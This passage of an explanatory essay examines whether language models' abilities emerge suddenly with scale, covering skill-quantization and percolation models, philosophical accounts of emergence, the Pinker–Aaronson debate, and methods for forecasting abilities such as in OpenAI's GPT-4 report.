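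To connect this with size, Michaud and colleagues assume every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so a network with ten times as many parameters can hold ten times as many skills, and the removable loss is proportional to N^−α. For data, they assume the network has to be trained on a certain number of uses of a skill to learn it. If that number is 100 in our example, the tenth skill takes about 16,000 predictions to learn and the hundredth takes about 1.6 million.

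The model also explains why some tasks improve suddenly and others gradually. If the skills a task needs are close together in the order, the network gains them at about the same size and its score jumps. If they are far apart, the score rises slowly.

The team tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 tasks. Each input had a label for the task and 100 digits, each 0 or 1. In each task, the network had to work out whether three of the digits contained an odd or even number of 1s, without being told which three mattered. Some tasks appeared much more often than others, following a power law. The networks learned each task rather suddenly above a certain size or amount of data, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. But the researchers had built the separate tasks and the power law into the problem. The experiment shows that many jumps can produce a smooth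 curve, but not that the smooth curves of language models arise this way.

They then examined Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that only convert tokens to and from numbers). For the six smaller models they looked at, the loss fell as a power law with α = 0.083, so a tenfold increase in size removed only about 17 percent of the removable loss. The loss on some individual tokens fell suddenly at one model size. Most tokens improved at several sizes, and they suggested that predicting those tokens takes many skills.

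That explanation would be hard to disprove, because a gradual improvement can always be described as many small jumps. The team acknowledged that their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces, and that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also trained only one model of each size, so some of the sudden improvements might have been due to chance.

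Later theories changed parts of the model. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law for how often subtasks occur, but suggests that networks learn many of them gradually and at the same time. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model of Michaud and colleagues predicts the effect of size well but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps. Sudden and gradual learning can produce the same smooth average, so we can't tell from the loss curve alone which is happening.

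### Tasks that need several skills at once

A score can rise steeply even if no single skill improves steeply. If a task needs several skills that succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing it is the product of their success rates. Success rates also multiply when an answer has several tokens, but here the multiplication comes from the task itself, so it would remain even if the answer were a single token.

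*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) tested this with small image generators. Each picture showed a circle or a triangle, which was red or blue and large or small. The training set included large red circles and pictures that differed from them in only one property, so it contained no small blue triangles. Other networks estimated the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were right, and the researchers multiplied the three.

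The model first learned to make the pictures it had seen, then those with one further change. Around the 40th epoch, it suddenly became able to make small blue triangles. The average of the three probabilities had improved much more smoothly. Their product rose late because one skill lagged, not because all three had improved together. The model could already produce the right shape and size but had trouble changing the colour.

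Okawa's team also worked out what would happen with more skills. If a network has a probability p of learning each skill at each step of training, and never forgets one, the chance that it knows all n skills after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.1, the chance that the network has learned one particular skill is 65 percent after 10 steps, 88 percent after 20 and 96 percent after 30. The chance that it has learned all of ten skills is 1.4, 27 and 65 percent at the same points.

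Combining more skills delays success surprisingly little. The network needs 7 steps for an even chance of knowing one skill, 26 for all ten skills and 48 for all hundred. A network that has most of the basic skills could therefore gain many combinations in a short time. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) started from scaling laws and a statistical account of how text draws on skills. They reached a related conclusion, that models become competent at combinations of skills at about the same scale as at the individual skills.

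This matters because a thousand skills make 499,500 pairs, too many for a developer to test. But the formula assumes that a network can always combine skills it knows separately, and Okawa's team found that it sometimes can't. When they chose the training pictures badly, their model learned to associate smallness with triangles. It then drew small triangles when it should have drawn small circles, and further training on the missing combinations didn't fix this.

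They also varied how many pictures of each kind they included. The model learned to change colours after about ten examples of large blue circles, but learned to change shapes only once the number of examples passed a higher threshold. They suggested that developers who want to keep a harmful skill out of a model might not have to remove every example of it from the training data. Relying on this would be risky, since large models might have a much lower threshold or learn the skill from related material.

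### When separate facts join up

Another explanation for sudden gains is that a network has learned enough separate facts to start connecting them. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) studied this by training a small transformer on an artificial language. The language had a grammar, 900 nouns, 18,000 properties and ten classes of things, such as people. Its rules determined which words could go together, so a man could walk but a telephone couldn't. Each training step used newly generated sentences, so sentences rarely repeated.

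The transformer learned to write grammatical sentences within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects could go together, going from almost no correct combinations to nearly all. Soon afterwards, it became much better at unscrambling sentences, whether the team scored whole sentences or single words. The loss dropped at these points too. In this case, a narrow skill improved quickly because the network had learned something more general that the skill depended on.

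The network took longer to learn which descriptions suited which nouns. It stayed at 10 to 15 percent correct for a while, then improved faster and reached 30 to 35 percent. The team calculated that memorising the pairs it had seen would have given at most 20 percent, so the network must have inferred some pairs it hadn't seen.

To explain the change, they used the mathematics of percolation, which describes how separate groups join into one large network as more links form. Each noun and each property can be pictured as a dot, with a line between two dots if they appear together in a sentence used to train the model. If the training sentences include "men walk", "lawyers walk" and "men can be stoic", a path connects "lawyer" to "stoic" through "walk" and "man". The model can then predict that lawyers can be stoic.

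Suppose a class has 90 nouns and 1,800 properties, which make 162,000 possible pairs, and the model has seen a share p of them at random. Each noun is linked to about p × 1,800 properties, and each of those is linked to about p × 90 nouns. So one noun leads to about p² × 162,000 others. If p is 0.2 percent, this number is 0.65 and the paths soon die out. If p is 0.3 percent, it is 1.46 and they can spread through much of the class. The threshold lies where the number equals 1, which is the same condition as for a chain reaction in uranium:

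p = 1 / √(nouns × properties)

In this example, the threshold is about 0.25 percent, or 400 pairs. With four times as many properties, the model would need about 800 pairs. In the experiments, adding properties did delay the improvement, and Lubana and colleagues report that their theory predicts how the delay grows.

Once the model crosses this threshold, the largest connected group starts small and grows as the model sees more pairs, so we should expect performance to start improving faster rather than to leap. Mixing different tasks can hide even this speedup. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) uses similar mathematics to describe how models combine skills. It finds that performance improves more smoothly on a task with parts at several levels of difficulty, because each part has its own threshold and the overall score is an average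 across the parts.

The experiments with pictures and the artificial language followed networks during training, so they don't directly show what happens when a network gets larger. Size would matter if larger networks needed fewer examples to learn each fact or could hold more facts, but neither theory includes a calculation of this.

### Runs that differ only by chance

Whether a network learns a skill can also depend on chance, as in the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues. In another experiment, the team trained 250 networks of each size to count, using sequences of up to 30 numbers, and tested them on sequences of 60. The graph of performance against size could show a nearly straight line or a sudden jump, depending on which runs they picked.

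Taking an average doesn't solve the problem. Zhao's team trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using examples that all fitted two rules. The correct English rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front. The other rule depends only on word order and moves the first auxiliary verb. For "The dog that can swim is barking", the correct rule gives "Is the dog that can swim barking?", while the other gives "Can the dog that swim is barking?"

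Models with three layers mostly scored around 70 percent on examples that distinguished the rules. Most models with six layers scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. If seven out of ten runs score 100 percent and three score zero, the average is 70 percent, the same as if every run scored 70, so someone who saw only the averages would miss the difference.

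Averaging across training runs can also make models appear to get worse at a task as they get larger. In the counting experiments, average accuracy fell over some ranges of size because a smaller share of runs succeeded, while accuracy among the successful runs didn't fall. Some of the U-shaped curves in published research on large models might have the same cause, but the researchers would have to repeat their training runs to find out.

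To describe a skill of this kind, we need two numbers for each network size: the chance that a run succeeds and how well the successful runs do. In the addition experiments, both mostly changed gradually, but the first successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer. Zhao's team calls this the minimum capacity for the task, and it is the best evidence here for a real threshold in size.

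### Do these results apply to large language models?

Grokking is the hardest of these results to apply to large language models. Nanda's network trained on the same few thousand problems thousands of times, whereas a language model usually sees most of its training text only once or a few times. Lubana and colleagues argue that explanations based on perfectly memorising the training data are unlikely to apply when the data is always new. However, Nanda's team found that when they gave their networks enough training problems, the long delay between memorising and generalising disappeared, but the loss still dropped sharply. So fresh data may prevent the delay without making learning gradual.

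Nanda's measures are also hard to reproduce for language models. They took a lot of manual work to develop and apply only to one small network and one kind of problem. A language model has many more mechanisms, and researchers don't know in advance which of them will produce a given ability.

The findings on induction heads apply better to large models, since these heads appeared in every model with more than one layer that Olsson's team studied, including large ones. But copying a repeated phrase is a much simpler ability than writing a program. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions directly to large models and compare their small networks to the mice that biologists study. When they repeated part of their work with photographs of faces, the model again tended to learn combinations closer to the training data first, but it learned one combination earlier than expected.

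The most direct test on language models is the Qwen experiment in the 2026 version of Zhao's paper. The half-billion-parameter versions split into two groups when exam questions made up 10 percent of the extra training text. At 5 percent, most versions failed to give valid answers, and above 20 percent they all did about as well as guessing or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model showed a similar split with a much smaller share of exam questions. Adding exam questions and using a larger model therefore had similar effects, as we would expect if a larger model needs fewer examples to learn the same skill.

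These versions all came from two trained models that could already answer exam questions, so the experiment tested whether they would recover an ability rather than gain it for the first time.

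## Is a sudden gain a new kind of ability?

Grokking shows that a network can change abruptly. But people who call an ability emergent often also mean that the larger model has a different kind of ability, not just a better version of an old one. The speed of the change doesn't show whether the ability is new in this sense.

Water, for example, changes suddenly when it boils, without becoming a new kind of thing. At ordinary pressure, its density falls about 1,600-fold when it turns to steam. Yet in *Emergence*, a long review, the physicist McKenzie (2025) counts this as a difference of degree, because water can also go from liquid to gas without boiling. If we raise the pressure far enough before heating the water and lower it again afterwards, all its properties change smoothly. Glass is the opposite case, because it goes from runny to rigid as it cools without any sharp transition.

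McKenzie calls a property emergent if the whole has it and the individual parts don't. Shininess is emergent in a lump of gold, for example, because a single gold atom isn't shiny. Mass isn't emergent, because the lump's mass is the sum of its atoms' masses. By this definition, addition is emergent in any network that can add, whatever its size, because no single unit can add. Wei and colleagues were asking a different question, because they compared large models with small ones, and a small model is not part of a large one.

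### Superconductivity and "More Is Different"

Much of this discussion takes its slogan from *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972). Anderson accepted that everything, including our minds, obeys the same fundamental laws. But he denied that someone who knew those laws could work out everything else from them, so he thought psychology was not just applied biology, nor biology just applied chemistry.

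Superconductivity is a good example. An ordinary metal resists an electric current because its electrons scatter off impurities and vibrating atoms. Niobium loses all its resistance within about 9 degrees of absolute zero, because its electrons form pairs that all move as parts of a single quantum wave. Disturbing one pair takes more energy than the cold metal can easily supply, so nothing slows the current. McKenzie notes that a few niobium atoms can't superconduct, but a large piece can.

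The laws of physics allow any timing equally for the peaks and troughs of that wave, but all the pairs settle on the same one. Physicists call this broken symmetry. An iron magnet also breaks a symmetry, because it points in one direction although the laws are the same for all directions. Looking back on his essay, Anderson (1991) described broken symmetry as a way for large collections of simple objects to develop complexity.

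The history of superconductivity supports him. Physicists discovered it in 1911 and had the laws needed to explain it by the late 1920s, but didn't explain it until 1957.

Physicists have a better reason than the sudden fall in resistance for calling superconductivity new. They found a simple description, the shared wave, that applies to the cold metal but not to the warm one. Nobody has found such a description for most of the abilities on Wei's list.

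### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of emergence. A property is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their rules, but nobody can work it out without running the whole process. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes the philosopher Mark Bedau, who in 1997 called this "underivability except by simulation". A property is strongly emergent if even someone who knew everything about the parts and had unlimited computing power couldn't derive it.

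Conway's Game of Life is a standard example of weak emergence. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down. The rules determine that number, but people found it by running the game.

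A language model's output can't be strongly emergent, because the model is a computer program and anyone who has its parameters can calculate the probability of every possible next token. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that consciousness is strongly emergent, but we can test whether a model can add without deciding whether it is conscious.

A model's abilities may well be weakly emergent, since the only sure way to find out what a network will learn is to train it. Vladimír Havlík's *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* cites a finding that changing one of a network's starting parameters by about a ten-billionth can alter the trained network as much as choosing new random values for all of them.

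Weak emergence doesn't rule out forecasts. Nobody can derive a model's exact loss without training it, yet developers forecast the loss fairly well by training smaller models and extrapolating from their losses. So even if every ability is weakly emergent, anyone who says abilities are unpredictable still needs separate evidence.

### A simpler description inside the network

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) sets a stricter test, taken from the study of complex systems. Under this test, an ability is emergent only if the network has reorganised itself in a way that allows a simpler description, and that description is enough to predict what the network does.

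Their standard example is a fluid. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, and the position and velocity of each take six numbers to describe, or 1.5 × 10^23 in all. But we can predict how hard the air will push on a piston from its pressure, volume and temperature, and knowing where every molecule is would add almost nothing to that prediction.

By this test, suddenness is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program may go from complete failure to success when someone writes the last loop, but nobody would call that emergence.

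They are also wary of comparing language models with crystals and magnets. Squeezing a quartz crystal produces a voltage across it, although nobody designed or trained the atoms to do this. The researchers call this "knowledge-out" emergence, because complex behaviour comes out of simple parts. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training adjusts each parameter separately, using text that people have already filled with facts and rules. The more that text contains about the world, the less surprising it is that a model can reproduce it.

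Knowledge-in systems can still have emergent properties. Birds in a flock keep their distance from each other, match their neighbours' direction and stay close to the group, so the whole flock steers around obstacles together. Researchers can describe both what each bird does and what the flock does. But test scores measure only a language model's outward behaviour, so Krakauer and colleagues want to know what has changed inside the model.

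Krakauer and colleagues would accept several kinds of evidence, such as a compressed internal model that the network actually uses, or a small set of features that it combines to represent many things. They call OthelloGPT a possible case. Researchers trained this transformer only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it developed an internal record of which discs were on which squares. But another team had concluded that the record was more like a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues saw only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, interpret the same research as showing that the record does affect the moves. Either way, the experiment didn't compare networks of different sizes.

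Krakauer and colleagues are more impressed by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard. As a network gets larger, its loss on new data sometimes falls, rises and then falls again. Guth and Ménard found that the statistical pattern in an image network's parameters changed in kind just as the loss peaked. The rise and fall in loss alone proves little, because ordinary curve-fitting can also produce it.

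The network that Nanda's team studied may be an even better example, although Krakauer and colleagues don't discuss it. Five frequencies were enough to describe how it added numbers. But it learned this method through longer training rather than an increase in size.

The test is weak because researchers still understand little of what happens inside large models. A new ability might have a simple internal description that nobody has found, so an ability that fails the test may still be emergent. Krakauer and colleagues also admit that nobody can say in advance which tasks require a network to reorganise itself and which only require it to extend what it already does. A company that finds a dangerous ability in its model can't wait for researchers to work this out.

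### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues think language models have at best shown emergent capabilities, not emergent intelligence. A capability is being good at some task. A calculator has many capabilities, but engineers put them there. By intelligence, they mean using a few compact ideas to solve many different problems. For example, the inverse-square law says that doubling the distance from a source reduces its effect to a quarter. Someone who has understood this for gravity can also apply it to electric charge and sound.

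Krakauer and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment on learning. Monkeys and humans can both learn two sets of arbitrary pairings between symbols by trial and error, and a characteristic pattern of activity then forms in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. But if someone explains the task to a human in words, the same pattern can form within minutes. They say that nobody has shown anything similar in a language model.

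A reasonable reply is that a language model can also start doing a new task as soon as someone describes it, without changing its parameters. That need not prove understanding, but researchers could test whether the instruction creates a compact structure inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues themselves mention some evidence of broad generalisation. Without fine-tuning, models trained on language could predict how certain physical systems would behave.

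Their definition also makes efficiency part of intelligence, so a model that solved every problem by brute force would not count as intelligent. They expect language models to surpass people at many tasks, much as calculators did at arithmetic. Someone could therefore agree with them that the next model won't be intelligent and still worry about what it will be able to do.

### The case for calling all these abilities emergent

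Havlík argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the abilities of neural networks are emergent in the same sense as many phenomena in physics and biology. A network consists of many simple units that interact in nonlinear ways, so their combined effect is not just the sum of their separate effects. If a network learns to recognise cats, no single unit or layer has that ability. Havlík calls the ability emergent because nobody can deduce it from the behaviour of the units.

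Havlík agrees with Krakauer and colleagues that a graph of scores against size is the wrong place to look for emergence. If developers had only ever built large models, they would have no smaller ones to compare them with, so they couldn't call any ability emergent by Wei's definition, even though the models would be the same. Havlík also points out that phase transitions in physics usually depend on something like temperature, not on adding more particles. He thinks size is only one of several causes, along with the network's design, its training and the prompt.

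The two papers differ on what counts as evidence for emergence. Krakauer and colleagues want researchers to find a simple internal explanation of an ability before calling it emergent, whereas Havlík calls an ability emergent because nobody can derive it from the units.

Small networks pose a problem for his version. Three units together can detect when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and no single unit can. The ability is therefore a property of the whole network, but we can derive it with a few lines of arithmetic. If we call it emergent, the word covers nearly everything that networks do. If we don't, an ability stops being emergent as soon as someone works out how it operates.

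Havlík could fairly answer that, in practice, three units are nothing like billions. But he also doubts that a detailed account of a network's units could explain its ability to generalise even in principle, and Nanda's team gave such an explanation for a small network.

### Is it just learning from examples?

Alternatively, the only important ability that larger models gain may be using the prompt better. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) argued for this in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* They ran more than 1,000 experiments on models with 60 million to 175 billion parameters, comparing results with and without solved examples in the prompt, and with and without instruction tuning. If a large model can do a task only with one of these aids, the ability may depend on the aid.

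Lu and colleagues concluded, as Havlík quotes them, that supposedly emergent abilities come from "a combination of in-context learning, model memory, and linguistic knowledge". People now usually give chatbots instructions without examples. Lu and colleagues suggested more cautiously that instruction tuning leads models to use in-context learning implicitly, calling this the more likely explanation.

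This could be a real explanation. If addition, word puzzles and riddles all depend on how well a model learns from its prompt, researchers have one thing to explain instead of many. They can also test it, because the ability should disappear when the prompt contains no examples. Without examples, GPT-3's score on three-digit addition fell from 80 to 34 percent, so most of the ability disappeared. Memorization can't easily explain the rest, because OpenAI's team found hardly any of the test problems in the training text.

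However, a few solved sums can't teach a model to add any two numbers. They mainly show it what kind of answer to give, so the model must already have most of the method. GPT-3's smaller versions saw the same kind of examples and still failed. The simplest measure of in-context learning doesn't explain the difference, since Olsson and colleagues found that models of very different sizes scored about the same on it. Larger models must be using the examples in some better way, but saying that they are better at in-context learning explains little until someone finds out how.

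Havlík objects that the prompt is part of how any network works. The network receives only numbers, and nothing marks some of them as examples and others as the question. He concludes that if a model can add after seeing examples, that is the model's own ability. He is right about that, but researchers know which parts of the prompt are examples and can remove them. The result also matters in practice, because if a dangerous ability appears only with good examples, an attacker has to know enough to write them.

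### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask whether any evidence could count against these claims about scale. They divide the scaling hypothesis into two parts. The weak hypothesis is that the loss on new data falls along a power law as training compute grows. Evidence could easily refute this, because the loss might stop falling or follow another curve. At one point they put the exponent between 0.1 and 0.35, but Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.050 for training compute, which would already refute that version. They find the weak hypothesis uninteresting by itself, because people care about the loss mainly as a sign of what a model can do.

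The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nothing could refute this hypothesis in its present form, because it includes no prediction of which abilities will appear or when. Supporters can count any new ability in the next model as a success, and if there is none, they can say it will come with the model after that.

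If emergent abilities must be unpredictable by definition, no correct prediction can count in favor of the strong hypothesis. For example, if a researcher correctly forecasts that a model with ten times the compute will learn to translate Basque, that ability no longer counts as emergent. This is another reason to judge novelty and unpredictability separately.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that researchers know how to test for cognitive abilities in a machine. Psychologists use tests to find out whether people and other great apes understand what others believe or want. They trust these tests partly because different tests tend to give similar results, and partly because it's clear why social animals would need this skill. Neither reason obviously applies to a language model. Some commentators have given GPT-4 an IQ of 150, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call such scores effectively meaningless.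 They don't conclude that machines lack cognitive abilities, because something can exist before anyone is able to measure it, as heat and cold did before thermometers.

Supporters of the strong hypothesis can reply that it's reasonable to expect discoveries without listing them in advance. An astronomer with a larger telescope expects to find new objects but can't name them. This expectation rests on the theory that a larger mirror collects more light and can therefore detect fainter objects. Supporters of scaling have a theory too. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that to predict text very well, a model has to learn about the world that produced it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think experiments such as the one with Othello give this idea some support, but they want researchers to say in advance which abilities they expect and how they will measure them.

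### Does "more intelligence" mean anything?

Larger models may gain many new abilities without having more of a single thing called intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued about this on Aaronson's blog in 2022.

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains the first exchange in full. In it, Pinker called the idea of general intelligence meaningless. He defined intelligence as using information to achieve a goal in some environment. For example, a good strategy for winning a basketball game is a terrible one for losing it on purpose. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and he expected AI to bring ever better gadgets but no all-purpose superintelligence.

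Aaronson said he couldn't define superintelligence, but he offered as an example an AI that did whatever Albert Einstein would do, a thousand times faster. Einstein took about ten years to get from special to general relativity, so the AI would need less than four days. If we would call this AI superintelligent, Aaronson argued, then whether anyone can build it is an engineering question rather than a philosophical one.

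Pinker replied that speed is not much help when there are too many possibilities to search. If a theory is a series of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the number of possible theories. A computer that works a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024. Experiments also take time, however fast the scientist thinks. Aaronson answered that his imaginary AI would have Einstein's talent for ignoring unpromising theories as well as the extra speed.

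Ernest Davis, another computer scientist, suggested in the comments that we imagine speeding up a mediocre scientist from 1910 who rejected both relativity and atoms. We would probably get thousands of mediocre papers. This is a good argument against treating speed as intelligence. But a larger model has more parameters than a smaller one, and training sets them differently. It isn't just the smaller model running faster, so we can't infer its abilities from either imaginary scientist.

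The second exchange, in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, turned to IQ. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a number called g. Pinker accepts g as a measure of differences between people, but he compared it to an overall rating for cars, which helps buyers but can't explain how an engine works. He also compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. We can easily imagine someone who flies and has X-ray vision, but no single thing called "superpower" makes both possible.

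Aaronson replied that a 19th-century sceptic could have said the same about computers, asking why one machine would play music, keep a calendar, send messages and do difficult sums. A single kind of device turned out to be able to do all of these. Pinker also warned against predicting technology from imagination instead of from costs and benefits. In the 1960s, people expected nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which are physically possible but would be very hard to build and of doubtful use. Aaronson thought his sceptic would have been right to tell computer designers how hard each task would be, but wrong to conclude that the whole idea made no sense.

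g may also be a poor guide to AI, because a model's abilities are so uneven. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes an experiment in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school word problems, such as the fact that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. All the models they tested did substantially worse. In people, the essay argues, one skill often predicts similar skills, but in AI it doesn't. However, larger models also tend to do better than smaller ones on most tests. An overall score could therefore be useful for comparing models, even if it can't tell us which questions a particular model will get wrong.

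Some of what Pinker wrote in 2022 is now out of date, including his remark that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write articles except to show that it could. His main objection doesn't depend on those claims. But Aaronson pointed out that the practical consequences might be the same whoever was right. If separate AI systems outperformed the best people at every task, human work would change just as much, whether or not anyone could define what the systems had in common.

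### Ranks and amounts

Sam Altman treated intelligence as an amount in *Three Observations*, a blog post from early 2025. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If so, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP would add as much as going from 10^25 to 10^26, although the second step uses ten times as much compute.

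Brock objects to this, using a 1997 paper by the psychologist Joel Michell. Michell argued that the amounts of a quantity must add up as well as have an order, just as two one-metre sticks laid end to end are as long as one two-metre stick. He said that psychologists had started scoring people's intelligence without first checking whether amounts of intelligence add up in this way.

A ranking doesn't show how large the differences between ranks are. On the scale that geologists use for the hardness of minerals, topaz scores 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, because each can scratch the one before. But corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, while diamond is about four times as hard as corundum. IQ scores similarly show where someone stands compared with other people, so a person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

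Suppose three models use 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and all we know is that each is more intelligent than the last. We could score them 1, 2 and 3, which would fit Altman's formula. But scores of 1, 4 and 9 would put them in the same order and make progress seem to speed up, while 1, 1.4 and 1.7 would make it seem to slow down. We can't say which scores are right unless we know what counts as an equal step in intelligence.

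The same objection applies to claims about sudden gains in ability. We can count correct answers, so a model that goes from 8 to 80 percent on three-digit addition really does get ten times as many sums right. But it doesn't follow that the model has ten times as much ability to add, or even that its ability changed suddenly.

One of the good replies from Altman's defenders is that a scale can start as a ranking and later gain equal steps. People could tell hot from cold long before physicists worked out what equal steps in temperature meant. Michell's argument allows for this, but it implies that someone still has to work out what equal steps in intelligence mean.

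They could also use the loss, which is a real quantity, since we can add up the losses on separate tokens. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, three successive tenfold increases in compute would remove 10.9, 9.7 and 8.6 percent of the original loss. These reductions are nearly equal, so Altman's formula is a fair approximation over that range. But the formula would then describe how well a model predicts text, and two models with the same loss can have different abilities.

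Altman might not need to measure intelligence. Brock also quotes him as writing that the value to society of steadily increasing intelligence grows faster than exponentially. By his formula, each extra unit of intelligence takes ten times the resources. If each unit also multiplied the value by ten, ten times the resources would produce ten times the value. If value grows faster than exponentially, ten times the resources should eventually produce more than ten times the value. Economists could try to test that by comparing what companies spend on AI with what people gain from it.

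## Can an ability be predicted before a larger model is trained?

Developers can forecast a larger model's loss quite well, but the laws they use don't directly predict its abilities. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, whereas most people want to know whether it can write a program or break into a computer. In an online discussion of the mirage paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, one commenter pointed out that the loss figures themselves don't explain why a model should be useful at 0.80 bits per character, largely useless at 0.90 and "a laughable toy" at 0.95.

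Larger models have kept gaining abilities so far, but we can't predict from that record which ability will come next, and a trend can stop without warning. Processor clock speeds rose for decades before levelling off in the 2000s, and no one could have predicted when from the earlier graph alone.

To forecast an ability, researchers have to learn how it depends on the loss or find another measure to extrapolate. How far ahead they can forecast depends mostly on whether smaller models already sometimes succeed at the task.

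### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known attempt appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI first forecast the loss. It trained small models in the same way as GPT-4, each with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with a floor:

L = a × C^b + c

Here C is training compute, b is a negative number and c is the floor. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and the final loss was very close to the curve.

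OpenAI also forecast an ability. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI took the logarithm of each pass rate, averaged over the problems, and found that the result roughly followed a power law:

−average(log pass rate) = α / C^k

Suppose the left-hand side is 4.0 for a model with one ten-thousandth of the final compute and 2.8 for one with a thousandth. Their typical (geometric mean) pass rates are e^−4.0, or 1.8 percent, and e^−2.8, or 6.1 percent. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the left-hand side by 0.7. After three more tenfold increases, the left-hand side is 2.8 × 0.7³, or 0.96, so we would forecast a typical pass rate of e^−0.96, or 38 percent, for the final model.

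OpenAI based its forecasts on models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered the forecasts before GPT-4's training ended. This is the kind of test that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want from people who say that scale brings new abilities. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It published a graph for the third easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

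The method doesn't work for problems that the small models never solve, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It was forecasting how a weak ability would grow. The 15 problems it left out would probably have been the most useful for studying new abilities. Outsiders also can't repeat the exercise, because OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size, training data or compute.

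OpenAI admitted that some abilities remained hard to predict and gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize. The model must decide whether a bet was worth taking. For example, someone has a 90 percent chance of losing 100 dollars and a 10 percent chance of winning 20, and happens to win. On average this bet loses 88 dollars, so the right answer is no. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the solved examples in the prompt are correct but misleading, because in all of them the good bets win and the bad ones lose. A model can match every example by looking only at whether the bet won.

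Accuracy on this task fell as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline.

### From compute to loss to score

Most later forecasts go through the loss. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, describe the usual procedure, which they were trying to improve. Researchers train several small models, then fit one curve for loss against compute and another for score against loss:

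loss = α × C^(−β) + γ

score = a × σ(b × (loss − l₀)) + c

Here σ is the S-shaped curve σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1. The score from guessing is c, and a is the most the score can rise above c. The score is halfway between c and c + a when the loss is l₀, and b sets how steep the rise is. Researchers usually measure this loss on the correct answers to the test questions, because it predicts the score better than the loss on general text does.

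Here is an invented example for a test with four options per question:

loss = 0.6 + (C / 10^20)^(−0.15)

score = 70 × σ(−20 × (loss − 1)) + 25

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.600 | 25.0 |
| 10^21 | 1.308 | 25.1 |
| 10^22 | 1.101 | 33.2 |
| 10^23 | 0.955 | 74.8 |
| 10^24 | 0.851 | 91.6 |

Suppose a developer has trained the three smallest models and wants to forecast how the fourth will perform. If both curves are exactly right, the forecast is 75 percent. Now suppose the developer measures the third model's loss as 1.121 instead of 1.101, an error of less than 2 percent.

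In a formula of this kind, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by a fixed fraction of the previous drop. The first drop is 0.292, and the second appears to be 0.187 instead of its true value of 0.207. The developer therefore expects a third drop of 0.119 instead of 0.146 and predicts a loss of 1.002 for the fourth model. Even with a perfect loss-to-score curve, that gives a forecast of 59 percent. An error of 0.02 in one measurement thus leads to an error of 0.047 in the predicted loss and more than 15 points in the predicted score.

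The error in loss changes the score so much because the fourth model is near the steepest part of the curve. At the halfway point the slope is 70 × 20 / 4, or 350 points per unit of loss, so every 0.01 of loss changes the score by 3.5 points. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, which is well past the rise, an error of 0.047 in the loss would change the score by only about one point. Forecasts are therefore least reliable at the scale where the score changes fastest, which is where a developer most needs them.

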